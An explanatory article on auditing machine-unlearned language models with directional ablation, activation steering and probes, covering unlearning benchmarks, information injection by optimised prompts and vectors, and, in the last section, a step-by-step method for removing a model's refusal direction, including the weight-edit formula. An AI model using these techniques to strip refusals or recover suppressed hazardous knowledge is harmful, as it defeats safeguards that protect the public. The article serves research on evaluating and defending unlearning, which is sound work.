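# Testing unlearned language models with steering, directional ablation and linear probes

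## Unlearned models and the question of what remains inside them

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen part of what it learned. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a language model may have memorised some of it. Authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their work. Safety researchers want public models to lack knowledge that helps someone build a weapon. The sure way to meet these demands is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, but this costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, in a comparatively short round of further training.

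Unlearning training usually uses two sets of text. The forget set contains the data whose influence the training should remove, and the retain set contains data whose influence it should preserve, often from a neighbouring subject. In one standard benchmark, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set comes from a fan encyclopaedia about them. The original model is the model just before this training, and the unlearned model is the result.

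Researchers disagree about what an unlearned model should be like. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of unlearning. Exact unlearning aims for a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set, approximate unlearning aims to reduce the statistical influence of the data being unlearned, and heuristic unlearning aims for a model that will not produce the forbidden content. The natural comparison for exact unlearning is a never-exposed model, a similar model that never trained on the knowledge in question. Such models are rarely available because building one takes a full training run on a corpus that provably excludes the topic, which few groups can afford (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026, *The Geometry of Ignorance*).

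### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra", and a developer tries to make it unlearn this fact. Afterwards the model replies "I don't know". Two quite different changes to the model could explain this reply.

When unlearning suppresses a fact, the weights that connect Australia with Canberra are still in place, but the new training has added something that stops the model from saying "Canberra". When unlearning removes the fact, the connection is gone. A model without that connection can only guess when asked to choose among Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. But a model with suppressed knowledge may do no better, and so look the same from outside, if whatever blocks the answer also disturbs the choice among the options.

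Changing the test conditions can reveal that an unlearned model still holds information it no longer gives when asked directly. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe an experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues on a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors. Given a full question from the forget set, the model made up an answer. Given only part of the same question, it could still produce the correct one. The partial question didn't contain the answer, so the answer must still have been in the weights.

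Removal is also hard to define, because a model may be able to infer a fact it never saw stated. A model that never saw a sentence naming Australia's capital may still have read that the federal parliament sits in Canberra, and could work out the capital from that. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to the same knowledge. This is one reason to compare an unlearned model, where possible, with one that was never exposed to the material, rather than expecting it to know nothing about the subject. Removal can also be partial. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level in which the knowledge inside the model is weaker than before but partly recoverable, and places most gradient-based methods at the shallower level of behavioural suppression.

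Even if a model never says "Canberra" again, it may matter whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Ren and colleagues think this depends on the use. Compliance with a data protection law may call for removal, while a filter on harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) take a stricter view in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They argue that an adversary may extract knowledge that stays in the weights, so a definition of success has to cover the model's internals or its behaviour under attack. The stricter view seems right wherever a developer publishes the weights, since the developer then has no control over how anyone runs the model. It is also right for any claim that a method has removed something, because such a claim is about the weights.

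### Hidden states and directions

Testing such a claim means looking at the computation between question and answer. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream, and its value at a given layer a hidden state. An output layer converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

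Zephyr-7B, an open model used in many unlearning experiments, has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers each and a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens. When it processes the question about Australia, the early layers mostly deal with the surface of the words. Deeper layers handle meaning and then the choice of output, according to research reviewed in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026). So a hidden state can contain the information that points to Canberra some way before the model outputs the word, even if it never does.

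Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, so that it could be drawn as a point on a plane. The horizontal coordinate is how strongly the state points to Canberra, and the vertical coordinate is how strongly it points to "I don't know". In the original model, the question produces the point (3, 0), and the later layers output "Canberra". After suppression, it produces (3, 4). The Canberra value is unchanged, but the "I don't know" value is now larger, so the model declines to answer. After removal, the question produces (0, 4).

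A direction is an arrow of length one in this space, along which some property varies. Here the arrow that points straight up, d = (0, 1), is the direction of declining to answer. Directional ablation subtracts from a hidden state h whatever part of it lies along d:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

For the suppressed state, h · d is 4, so the subtraction gives (3, 0), the same state as in the original model, and the answer "Canberra" returns. For the state after removal, the same subtraction gives (0, 0), which the later layers cannot turn into an answer. Activation steering also moves the suppressed state to (3, 0), by adding a chosen vector, in this case (0, −4). A linear probe leaves the state unchanged and checks whether a straight line separates states that carry the answer from states that do not.

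With real hidden states, the tester has to estimate the direction, usually by subtracting the average hidden state over one group of prompts from the average over another. Suppose the estimate came out as (0.6, 0.8). The point (3, 4) lies entirely along that direction, so ablation would delete the answer together with the refusal, and a tester who saw no recovery might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Failing to recover knowledge this way is therefore weak evidence that it was removed.

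### How the main methods unlearn

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering, rather than raising, the probability of each next token in the forget set's texts. The probability can keep shrinking towards zero and the objective has no lower bound, so the method tends to severely damage the model's general ability if it runs for long. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit that damage.

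Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced the method and derives it by dropping the preferred answer from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO weakens the updates as the rejected answer becomes less likely. Relative to plain gradient ascent, each example's gradient has a weight of 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting that researchers often fix at 0.1. The weight starts at 1 and, with β at 0.1, falls to about one-fiftieth by the time a long answer has become 10²⁰ times less likely.

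A developer can also keep both halves of the pair and use DPO directly, with "I don't know" (IDK) or a similar refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Xiang and colleagues use this as their main unlearning method, but Łucki and colleagues use nearly the same method as an example of ordinary safety training to compare with unlearning. They wrote 80 different refusals for it with the help of GPT-4.

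Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states instead of answers. It trains a few layers so that text on the forbidden topic produces something close to a fixed random vector, while hidden states on other text stay as they were. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, though they concede that changing only three layers may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it. In their survey, Ren and colleagues class RMU and IDK training as methods intended only to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove it. However, they find no theoretical guarantee and no direct empirical evidence that gradient ascent removes any knowledge.

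### What the benchmarks measure

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest score, so even a model that would refuse in conversation gives an answer. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points on the biology questions. A model without the knowledge can also beat 25% if some wrong options are easy to spot.

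Developers read WMDP scores alongside a test of general ability, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Li and colleagues' experiments with LLMU, an older method that builds on gradient ascent, show why the second score is needed. LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while the model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00. RMU lowered the biology score to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, with a loss of one point on MMLU. The cybersecurity score fell only half as far as the biology score, so there is less room for a recovery to show.

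Łucki and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the same biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%. It scored 29.9% after RMU, 29.5% after NPO and 27.9% after DPO. RMU scrambles hidden states and DPO teaches refusals, yet their scores are two points apart, so nobody could tell from these scores what each method had done to the knowledge.

For *TOFU*, a Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A tester first trains a model on all 4,000 pairs and then makes it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them before this training; Peleg and colleagues found that ten chat models without it got none of the TOFU questions right. The training is short, so a tester can also train a second model on only the retained authors,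 which provides the never-exposed model that WMDP lacks.

Scoring is more complicated because the answers are free text. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. The truth ratio is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true one, adjusted for length. The ratio is low when the model has learned the fact. *TULIP* (2026) defines forget quality as the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the never-exposed model. This is a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) treats a p-value below 0.05 as failed unlearning.

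This test has no chance rate. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, which is likely when there are few questions. With two authors, there are 40 questions, and the models can still pass when their cumulative distributions are almost 30 percentage points apart at the widest gap. With 20 authors, the limit is about 10 points.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, taken from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. One score gives the model the opening of a passage and uses ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original. Another applies ROUGE to the model's answers about the content. A third measures whether an outsider could detect that the text was in the training data. A method can fail this test by suppressing the text too strongly, because an abnormally low probability also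 reveals that the text was there. The other three criteria cover general usefulness, large forget sets and repeated requests. MUSE has no fixed chance rate either. It compares scores with those of a model retrained without the forget set, and even that model's answers will share some words with the true ones.

### White-box access and the three tests

All these scores come from a model's outputs or output probabilities. Ablation, steering and probing need white-box access, meaning the tester holds the weights and can read and change hidden states while the model runs. RMU was designed to withstand users with black-box access, such as customers who send prompts to a company's server. A white-box test is therefore not a fair test of whether RMU works as intended, but it is a fair test of whether the knowledge has gone.

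All of these tests require the model's weights, but they differ in what else they require. To find a direction or a steering vector, a tester can run the original and the unlearned model on the same prompts and take the difference between their hidden states. Without the original model, the tester can contrast prompts on the forgotten topic with ordinary text. Neither method requires the correct answers, although prompts can contain them by accident. A linear probe needs the correct answers because it learns from labelled questions. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states. It needs no training, and the tester uses the correct answers only for marking. None of these tests changes the weights, so any correct answer that the tester did not supply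 must come from what unlearning left in the weights or from a lucky guess.

| Test | What it changes or reads | What a positive result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | Subtracts one direction from the hidden states as the model runs | The model answers again, so the knowledge was still in the weights and the unlearning depended on that direction |
| Activation steering | Adds a chosen vector to the hidden states as the model runs | The model answers again, so the knowledge was still in the weights, provided that the vector did not carry the answers |
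| Linear probe (or logit lens, without training) | Reads the hidden states and changes nothing | The hidden states still carry information about the answers, whether or not the model can use it, provided that the probe did not learn the answers from its training questions |

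## Why a test that supplies little is stronger evidence

A test can supply the knowledge that the tester then finds, which is called information injection. Suppose a tester tells an unlearned model that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then asks for the capital. If the model answers "Canberra", that isn't evidence that the fact was still in the weights, because a model never trained on the fact would have given the same answer. Testers can also supply answers without noticing, in a string of odd tokens or a vector of 4,096 numbers.

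A test is content-bearing if its prompts, training data or optimised inputs may contain the answers, and low-information if its inputs contain almost no information about them. Ablation, steering and probing can each be either kind, depending on how the tester builds them.

### Two success rates

The worth of a result depends on how often the test succeeds on models that retain the knowledge, and how often it succeeds on models from which the knowledge is gone. "Succeeds" here means that the test brings back some share of the lost score, which the tester fixed in advance. Bayes' rule combines the two rates:

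odds of retention after a success = odds before × P(success | retained) / P(success | gone)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. After a failure, the same rule applies with the two failure rates in place of the success rates.

Here is an example with invented figures. Before either test, the tester thinks retention and removal equally likely.

| Invented figures | Low-information test | Content-bearing test |
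|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on models that retain the knowledge | 60% | 99% |
| Succeeds on models without the knowledge | 2% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 30 | 1.1 |
| Probability of retention after a success | 97% | 52% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Probability of retention after a failure | 29% | 9% |

The low-information test misses two in five of the models that retain the knowledge, but its success is still far better evidence of retention than a content-bearing test's success, because it hardly ever succeeds on a model that has nothing to recover. Failures are stronger evidence when they come from the content-bearing test. A low-information test can fail merely because the tester estimated a direction poorly, so one failure only lowers the probability of retention to 29%. If a test that nearly supplies the answers still fails, retention becomes unlikely.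 Someone who wants to show that knowledge survived unlearning should therefore look for successes with low-information tests, and a developer who wants to show that it is gone should report failures of content-bearing tests.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave retention a 10% chance would raise that to 77% after a success with the low-information test, but only to 11% after a success with the other test. Reducing false successes is the better way to make a success stronger evidence. Cutting their rate from 2% to 1% doubles the likelihood ratio to 60, whereas raising the rate of true successes from 60% to 90% only increases it to 45.

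### Estimating the rates

Real rates have to come from models whose training history the tester knows. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) set up two pools of such models, 30 trained on the information in TOFU's forget set, in various formats, and 30 trained without it. It calls a metric faithful if the metric separates the two pools. It measures separation by the AUC, the probability that a random model from the first pool scores higher than a random model from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

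*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 metrics on pools of this kind. The paper's own metric, which moves hidden states between models, scored highest at 0.971. The truth ratio scored 0.947, a metric based on the logit lens scored 0.927, and ROUGE scored only 0.722.

An AUC measures how well a metric ranks models, but the likelihood argument needs two success rates at one fixed cut-off. Thirty models without the knowledge give only a rough estimate of the false success rate. Even if the test succeeds on none of them, the true rate could be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. With a 60% success rate on models that retain the knowledge, the likelihood ratio would then be about 6, and the probability that a model retains the knowledge after a success would be 86% instead of 97%. A tester would need about 150 models without the knowledge,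 and no successes among them, to support the 2% figure.

The first pool also cannot be used to measure how often a test gets past suppression, because its models learned the forget set and never went through unlearning, so nothing suppresses their knowledge. Models that certainly hold suppressed knowledge are harder to find. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It used a separate measure of the knowledge left in the hidden states of unlearned models, then tried two attacks that supply little: fine-tuning on a few harmless examples and ablating a direction. In every case, across several model sizes, datasets and unlearning methods, the attacks succeeded more where the measure had found more knowledge. This is what one would expect if their success reflects retention, but the correlation does not establish either of the two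 rates.

### Rules for keeping the answers out

For safety purposes, Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if any method can recover significant accuracy either without updating the weights or by updating them with data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A Wikipedia article on bridges, for example, has almost no mutual information with a question about viruses.

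The first half of this criterion is too generous. Łucki and colleagues reason that a method which leaves the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge that unlearning left in them, but telling a model the answer, as in the Canberra example, also leaves the weights unchanged. The second half, the limit on mutual information, is sound, but it should apply to prompts and vectors as well as to training data.

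Feng and colleagues propose a principle of minimal information injection, under which a test should put as little new information as possible into the unlearned model, whether through prompts or weight changes. They also recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit in bits on the information the test may supply. They concede that their ways of counting the bits are heuristic.

If retained knowledge took a lot of information to bring out, tests with a strict budget would nearly always fail and so be useless. Research on fine-tuning suggests that it often takes very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance that fine-tuning adds. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance,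 if training only elicits a capability the model already has. Both results concern abilities that are dormant after ordinary training. Unlearning may hide knowledge more thoroughly, so these results make the 60% in the example plausible but don't confirm it.

For tests that train something, such as a probe, there is a way to count the bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length of a training run with n examples as

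EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the average loss on fresh examples after training. Measured in bits, the loss is the length of the message needed to supply the model with the right answer. A model that can only guess among four options has a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model trains on 50 four-option questions. Its loss is 2 bits on each of the first ten, then 1.2 bits on each of the rest and on fresh questions. The EDL is 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. On 1,000 fresh questions, the model's total loss is now 800 bits lower than before training. If the 1,000 answers are independent facts, 8 bits cannot have contained them, so most of the gain must come from information the model already had.

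The independence condition is essential. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can remove a lot of uncertainty if it reveals a rule that many answers follow. A small injection can then teach the model a lot. This is a real concern with TOFU because its questions about different authors share patterns.

### Tests that succeed on any model

Optimised inputs show how badly a test can mislead when it supplies content to the model. One such input is a soft token, a vector that a tester feeds into the model in place of a word's vector. Because it need not match any word, the tester can adjust it in small steps, each making a chosen completion more likely. The tester must already have that completion to do this.

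In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used soft tokens to extract TOFU answers from three kinds of model: one that had never trained on TOFU, one that had trained on all of it, and seven that had then unlearned part of it by different methods. They appended soft tokens to each question and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps. If the model did not produce the answer, they doubled the number of tokens and tried again.

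| Average number of soft tokens needed | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed model | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Model trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Seven unlearned models | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The answers were as easy to extract from the never-exposed models as from the others. With 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough to extract every answer. If success means extracting the answer, this test always succeeds on both kinds of model, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a success does not change the odds.

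Chen, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models in the number of tokens needed, so they had no evidence that fewer are needed where the knowledge survives. However, their comparison was not very sensitive and could have missed a small difference. The smallest p-value was 0.509, for a gap of 0.45 tokens, which implies only about 50 observations per model given the wide spread between questions. They also trained a classifier to distinguish soft tokens optimised on the never-exposed model from those optimised on the TOFU-trained one. It fitted those examples, but its results on the unlearned models were inconclusive.

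The same researchers then used soft tokens to make models produce strings of random characters, which no model can have memorised. One soft token could produce a string of 150 characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten could produce more than 400. They drew each character from a set of 94, so 150 characters contain about 980 bits, all of which must have come from the soft token. Some runs needed up to ten restarts, but a tester who wants a positive result can also restart.

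### How much a prefix can hold

A tester can supply less information through a string of ordinary tokens than through a soft token, because each ordinary token must come from the vocabulary. Łucki and colleagues optimised a prefix of 100 ordinary tokens and placed it before every WMDP biology question. The RMU model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues ask whether the prefix might have contained the answers. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, each token can carry about 15 bits, so a 100-token prefix can carry about 1,500. Specifying the correct option among four takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of some 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits, which would fit in the prefix.

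Their estimate actually understates the problem, since a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right for nothing. The least information per question that allows an accuracy of a among four options is

2 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/3) bits

At 55% this comes to 0.29 bits, or about 370 bits for the whole set. A 100-token prefix could hold that four times over.

But a prefix can have room for the answers without containing them. To show that a prefix can transfer answers, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions. They used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on this model, then added the prefix to the original Llama-3.2-1B. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

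They take this as evidence that the prefix injected knowledge. They may be right, but they report no control prefix in the main text, such as one optimised on a model that had overfitted to a different exam. A small model may score 39.9% partly because it handles the multiple-choice format badly, and a good prefix might help with that without supplying any biology. Either way, an optimised prefix added 14 points to a model that had undergone no unlearning, which is reason enough to distrust a similar rise in an unlearned model.

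### How much a vector can hold

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, over forty times as many as the prefix. The answer key to the 1,273 WMDP biology questions takes 2,546 bits.

Models can use a fair part of this capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised one input vector per text without changing the model. From one vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,870 bits, which is 7% of the theoretical capacity but nearly twice the size of the WMDP answer key. With random words instead of prose, the passages were shorter, up to 792 tokens, but the reduction was similar at about 4,540 bits. The information was therefore in the vector and did not depend on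 what the model knew of the books.

Reciting a passage from the beginning is easier than giving the right answer to whichever question comes up. *ReFT* (2024) tested something closer to the second task by training an edit to store random pairs of a prompt and a one-token answer. The edit moved a hidden state along a single direction, by an amount that depended on the input, and could reliably store up to 256 pairs. Ablation and steering also change hidden states along a single direction, so their simplicity doesn't guarantee that they can't inject answers if someone optimises the direction on those answers.

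Making a model reproduce a text is also different from giving it knowledge it can use. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard, optimising vectors until the model reproduced the text without error. For Llama-3.1-8B this worked for about 1,440 tokens on average. When they placed these vectors in front of other tasks, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell, even with the original text still in the context, and it failed almost entirely when it had to write its answers. They conclude that the vectors steer the output in a brittle way. A tester who recovers answers with an optimised vector should therefore check what else the model can still do with the vector in place.

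### Where a vector comes from

A vector's size in bits doesn't show whether it supplies the answers. Any vector of this length has room for them, but a vector of random numbers fills the same 65,536 bits and has nothing to do with virology. Whether the vector supplies the answers depends on the data and models the tester computed it from, because it cannot contain more about the answers than they do.

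Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on six WMDP questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. Those letters cannot have supplied the answers to the other 1,267 questions, however much information the prefix could hold. But the optimisation also used the original model. Its target was text that the original model had generated, and a penalty term pulled the unlearned model's hidden states towards those of the original. The prefix could therefore have picked up the remaining answers only from the original model. The overfitted model has the same role in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

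The table ranks the usual sources of a vector, from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the vector | What goes into it | How answers could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Nothing | Only if the tester tries many and keeps the one that scores best |
| Requests that a chat model refuses, contrasted with requests it answers | Prompts on other subjects | Some of the requests may touch on the forgotten topic |
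| Unlearning of unrelated facts | Hidden states before and after a model unlearned something else | The facts may be less unrelated than they seem |
| Original minus unlearned model, averaged over forget-set prompts | Prompts on the topic and the hidden states of both models | Through the wording of the prompts, or through the original model |
| A separate vector for each question | The question, and often the original model's hidden state for it | Directly, if the original model had worked out the answer |
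| Optimisation on the answers | The answers | By design |

The first three sources contain almost nothing about the target facts, so success with any of them is strong evidence that the model has retained those facts. To get the third, the tester has the original model unlearn some other facts by the same method and records how its hidden states change. If the change is the same whatever facts the method suppresses, removing that change should also bring back the target facts, without the tester running any prompts about them.

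A steering vector computed separately for each question may supply the answer itself, but some such vectors don't. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built theirs from the unlearned model alone. For a question such as one about Harry Potter's friends, they added random noise to the vectors representing "Harry Potter" and averaged the resulting hidden states over several noisy copies. They subtracted this average from the normal hidden state to capture what the name contributes, then added the difference back while the model wrote its answer. Because they computed the vector without the original model or the correct answer, it can't supply knowledge that the unlearned model lacks.

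The results are mixed. The biggest gain was on a Llama 3 model that had unlearned 30 real people by gradient ascent, where the score rose from 0.274 to 0.538. On a TOFU model that had unlearned with NPO, the score rose only from 0.264 to 0.266. Even the large gain is hard to interpret, because several unlearned models scored higher than the original model's 0.794 on this measure, a form of ROUGE-L. Something besides knowledge, perhaps reply length, must affect the score.

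### Is the original model a channel?

The original model has all the answers, so a vector computed from the difference between it and the unlearned model could indirectly add those answers to the unlearned model.

With a single question it certainly can be. Let u be the unlearned model's hidden state for the question and o the original model's. The difference is o − u, and adding it to the unlearned model's state gives

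u + (o − u) = o

The unlearned model now continues from the original model's hidden state. If that state already encodes "Canberra", the later layers only need to decode it, and the result is not evidence about the unlearned model's weights before that layer.

Averaging over 1,000 prompts changes this, because each prompt contributes only a thousandth of the mean and the individual answers largely cancel. The mean keeps what the differences have in common, such as the effect of the unlearning itself or a general pull towards the topic. If the tester also keeps the test questions out of the average, the vector cannot contain the original model's hidden states for them. Adding the same vector to every question can make the model favour a subject or the letter C, but it is unlikely to supply 1,273 separate answers.

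The best evidence comes from tests that don't use the original model. Łucki and colleagues computed ablation directions from the unlearned model alone, using either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions as the harmless contrast. They compared the results with those from directions computed with the help of the original model.

| WMDP biology accuracy after ablation | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
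| Direction from the unlearned model, contrast with Wikipedia | 52.5% | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Direction from the unlearned model, contrast with MMLU | 54.6% | 42.2% | 56.1% |
| Direction from the original and unlearned models | 64.9% | 45.7% | 56.1% |

For NPO and DPO, the better of the two directions computed from the unlearned model alone did at least as well as the one that also used the original model. For RMU, ablation recovered about 65% to 72% of the accuracy lost to unlearning when the direction came from the unlearned model alone, and all of it when the direction also used the original. Injection cannot explain the 65% to 72%. The rest could be injected content, but it could equally come from a cleaner estimate of the direction, since the activations of two nearly identical models on the same prompts differ in little except the effect of unlearning. The second explanation seems likelier,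 because a direction averaged over many prompts is poorly suited to carrying separate facts.

Where a never-exposed model exists, a tester can measure what the original model contributes. Lee, Kim and Jo do this with their Unlearning Depth Score. They copy hidden states from the unlearned model into the original one and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. A small fall alone would prove little, because the original model may supply the answer from its own weights. So they repeat the procedure with hidden states from the never-exposed model and divide the first fall by the second. If, hypothetically, the unlearned model's states lowered the log-probability by 0.5 and the never-exposed model's lowered it by 2.0, the ratio would be 0.25, and about three quarters of the knowledge at that layer would remain. As a check, they scored 1-billion-parameter models that had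 never seen a tenth or a half of the forget set, and got 0.15 and 0.50 respectively.

The same kind of control works for a steering vector. A tester can compute the average difference between the original and never-exposed models' activations on some of the forget-set prompts, add it to the never-exposed model's activations, and ask that model about the facts in the remaining prompts. If it begins to answer correctly, the vector carries content from the original model, and success on the unlearned model would be weaker evidence that it retained the facts. This control is practical for TOFU but not for WMDP, which lacks a never-exposed model. For WMDP, a direction computed without the original model is safer, even if it recovers less accuracy.

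## Removing the refusal direction

Safety training can make a chat model refuse to explain how to pick a lock, but the model usually still contains some information about locks. Unlearning may also suppress a fact through refusal without erasing it. If so, removing the refusal direction should bring the answer back.

This method comes from research on safety training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Ablating this direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. The researchers did not test unlearned models, but a tester can apply their procedure to any model that refuses.

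### Finding the direction

The procedure starts with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. The tester runs the model on each instruction and records the hidden states at the tokens that the chat format places between the instruction and the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For each layer and each of these tokens, the tester averages the hidden states over each set and subtracts:

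difference in means = average over harmful instructions − average over harmless instructions

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues chose among them using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They ablated each candidate and measured how likely the model still was to begin its reply to a harmful instruction with a typical refusal token, such as "I". They picked the candidate that left the least refusal, subject to three conditions: adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. A direction from those layers might only block the word "I" without affecting whether the model refuses.

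### A worked example and the equivalent weight edit

Suppose a model's hidden states have three numbers and average (2, 5, 6) over harmful instructions and (2, 2, 2) over harmless ones. The difference is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is r = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The model then reads a question about Australia and produces h = (3, 2, 6), where the first number carries the answer, "Canberra". Since h · r = 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6, directional ablation subtracts 6r = (0, 3.6, 4.8) and leaves h′ = (3, −1.6, 1.2). This state has no component along r, and the number that carries the answer is still 3. Arditi and colleagues ablate r at every layer and every token because later layers could otherwise write the direction back.

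An edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream through certain matrices, and the tester removes r from everything those matrices can write:

W′ = W − r (rᵀ W)

If a layer would add (1, 0, 5), which has a component of 4 along r, the edited layer adds (1, −2.4, 1.8), which has none. Once the tester has edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, no hidden state can have a component along r. The tester can then run the edited model on any benchmark without special software.

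On MMLU and two other tests of ability, all but two of the edited models scored within the margin of error of the originals. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, for instance from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama-3 70B. How well the edit worked depended on the system prompt. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of the harmful requests in one benchmark with its standard system prompt and 79.9% without it.

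### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say their way of extracting the direction is probably not the best. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. In three model families, they found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found refusal directions that are independent in the sense that ablating one hardly changes how strongly the others appear in the hidden states. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together overcame refusal more often than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

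To ablate several directions at once, the tester finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them, uses these as the columns of a matrix Q and computes h′ = h − QQᵀh. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this operation for defence. Its training procedure ablates every refusal direction found so far, which pushes the model to develop another. A developer could therefore build a model that keeps refusing after a tester removes one direction. Models trained without this defence may also be getting harder to ablate. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared four main pairs of older and newer models, and in three of them more refusal survived ablation in the newer model.

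A more pressing problem for unlearning is that "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" are different kinds of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds. After they ablated the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed every kind of refusal.

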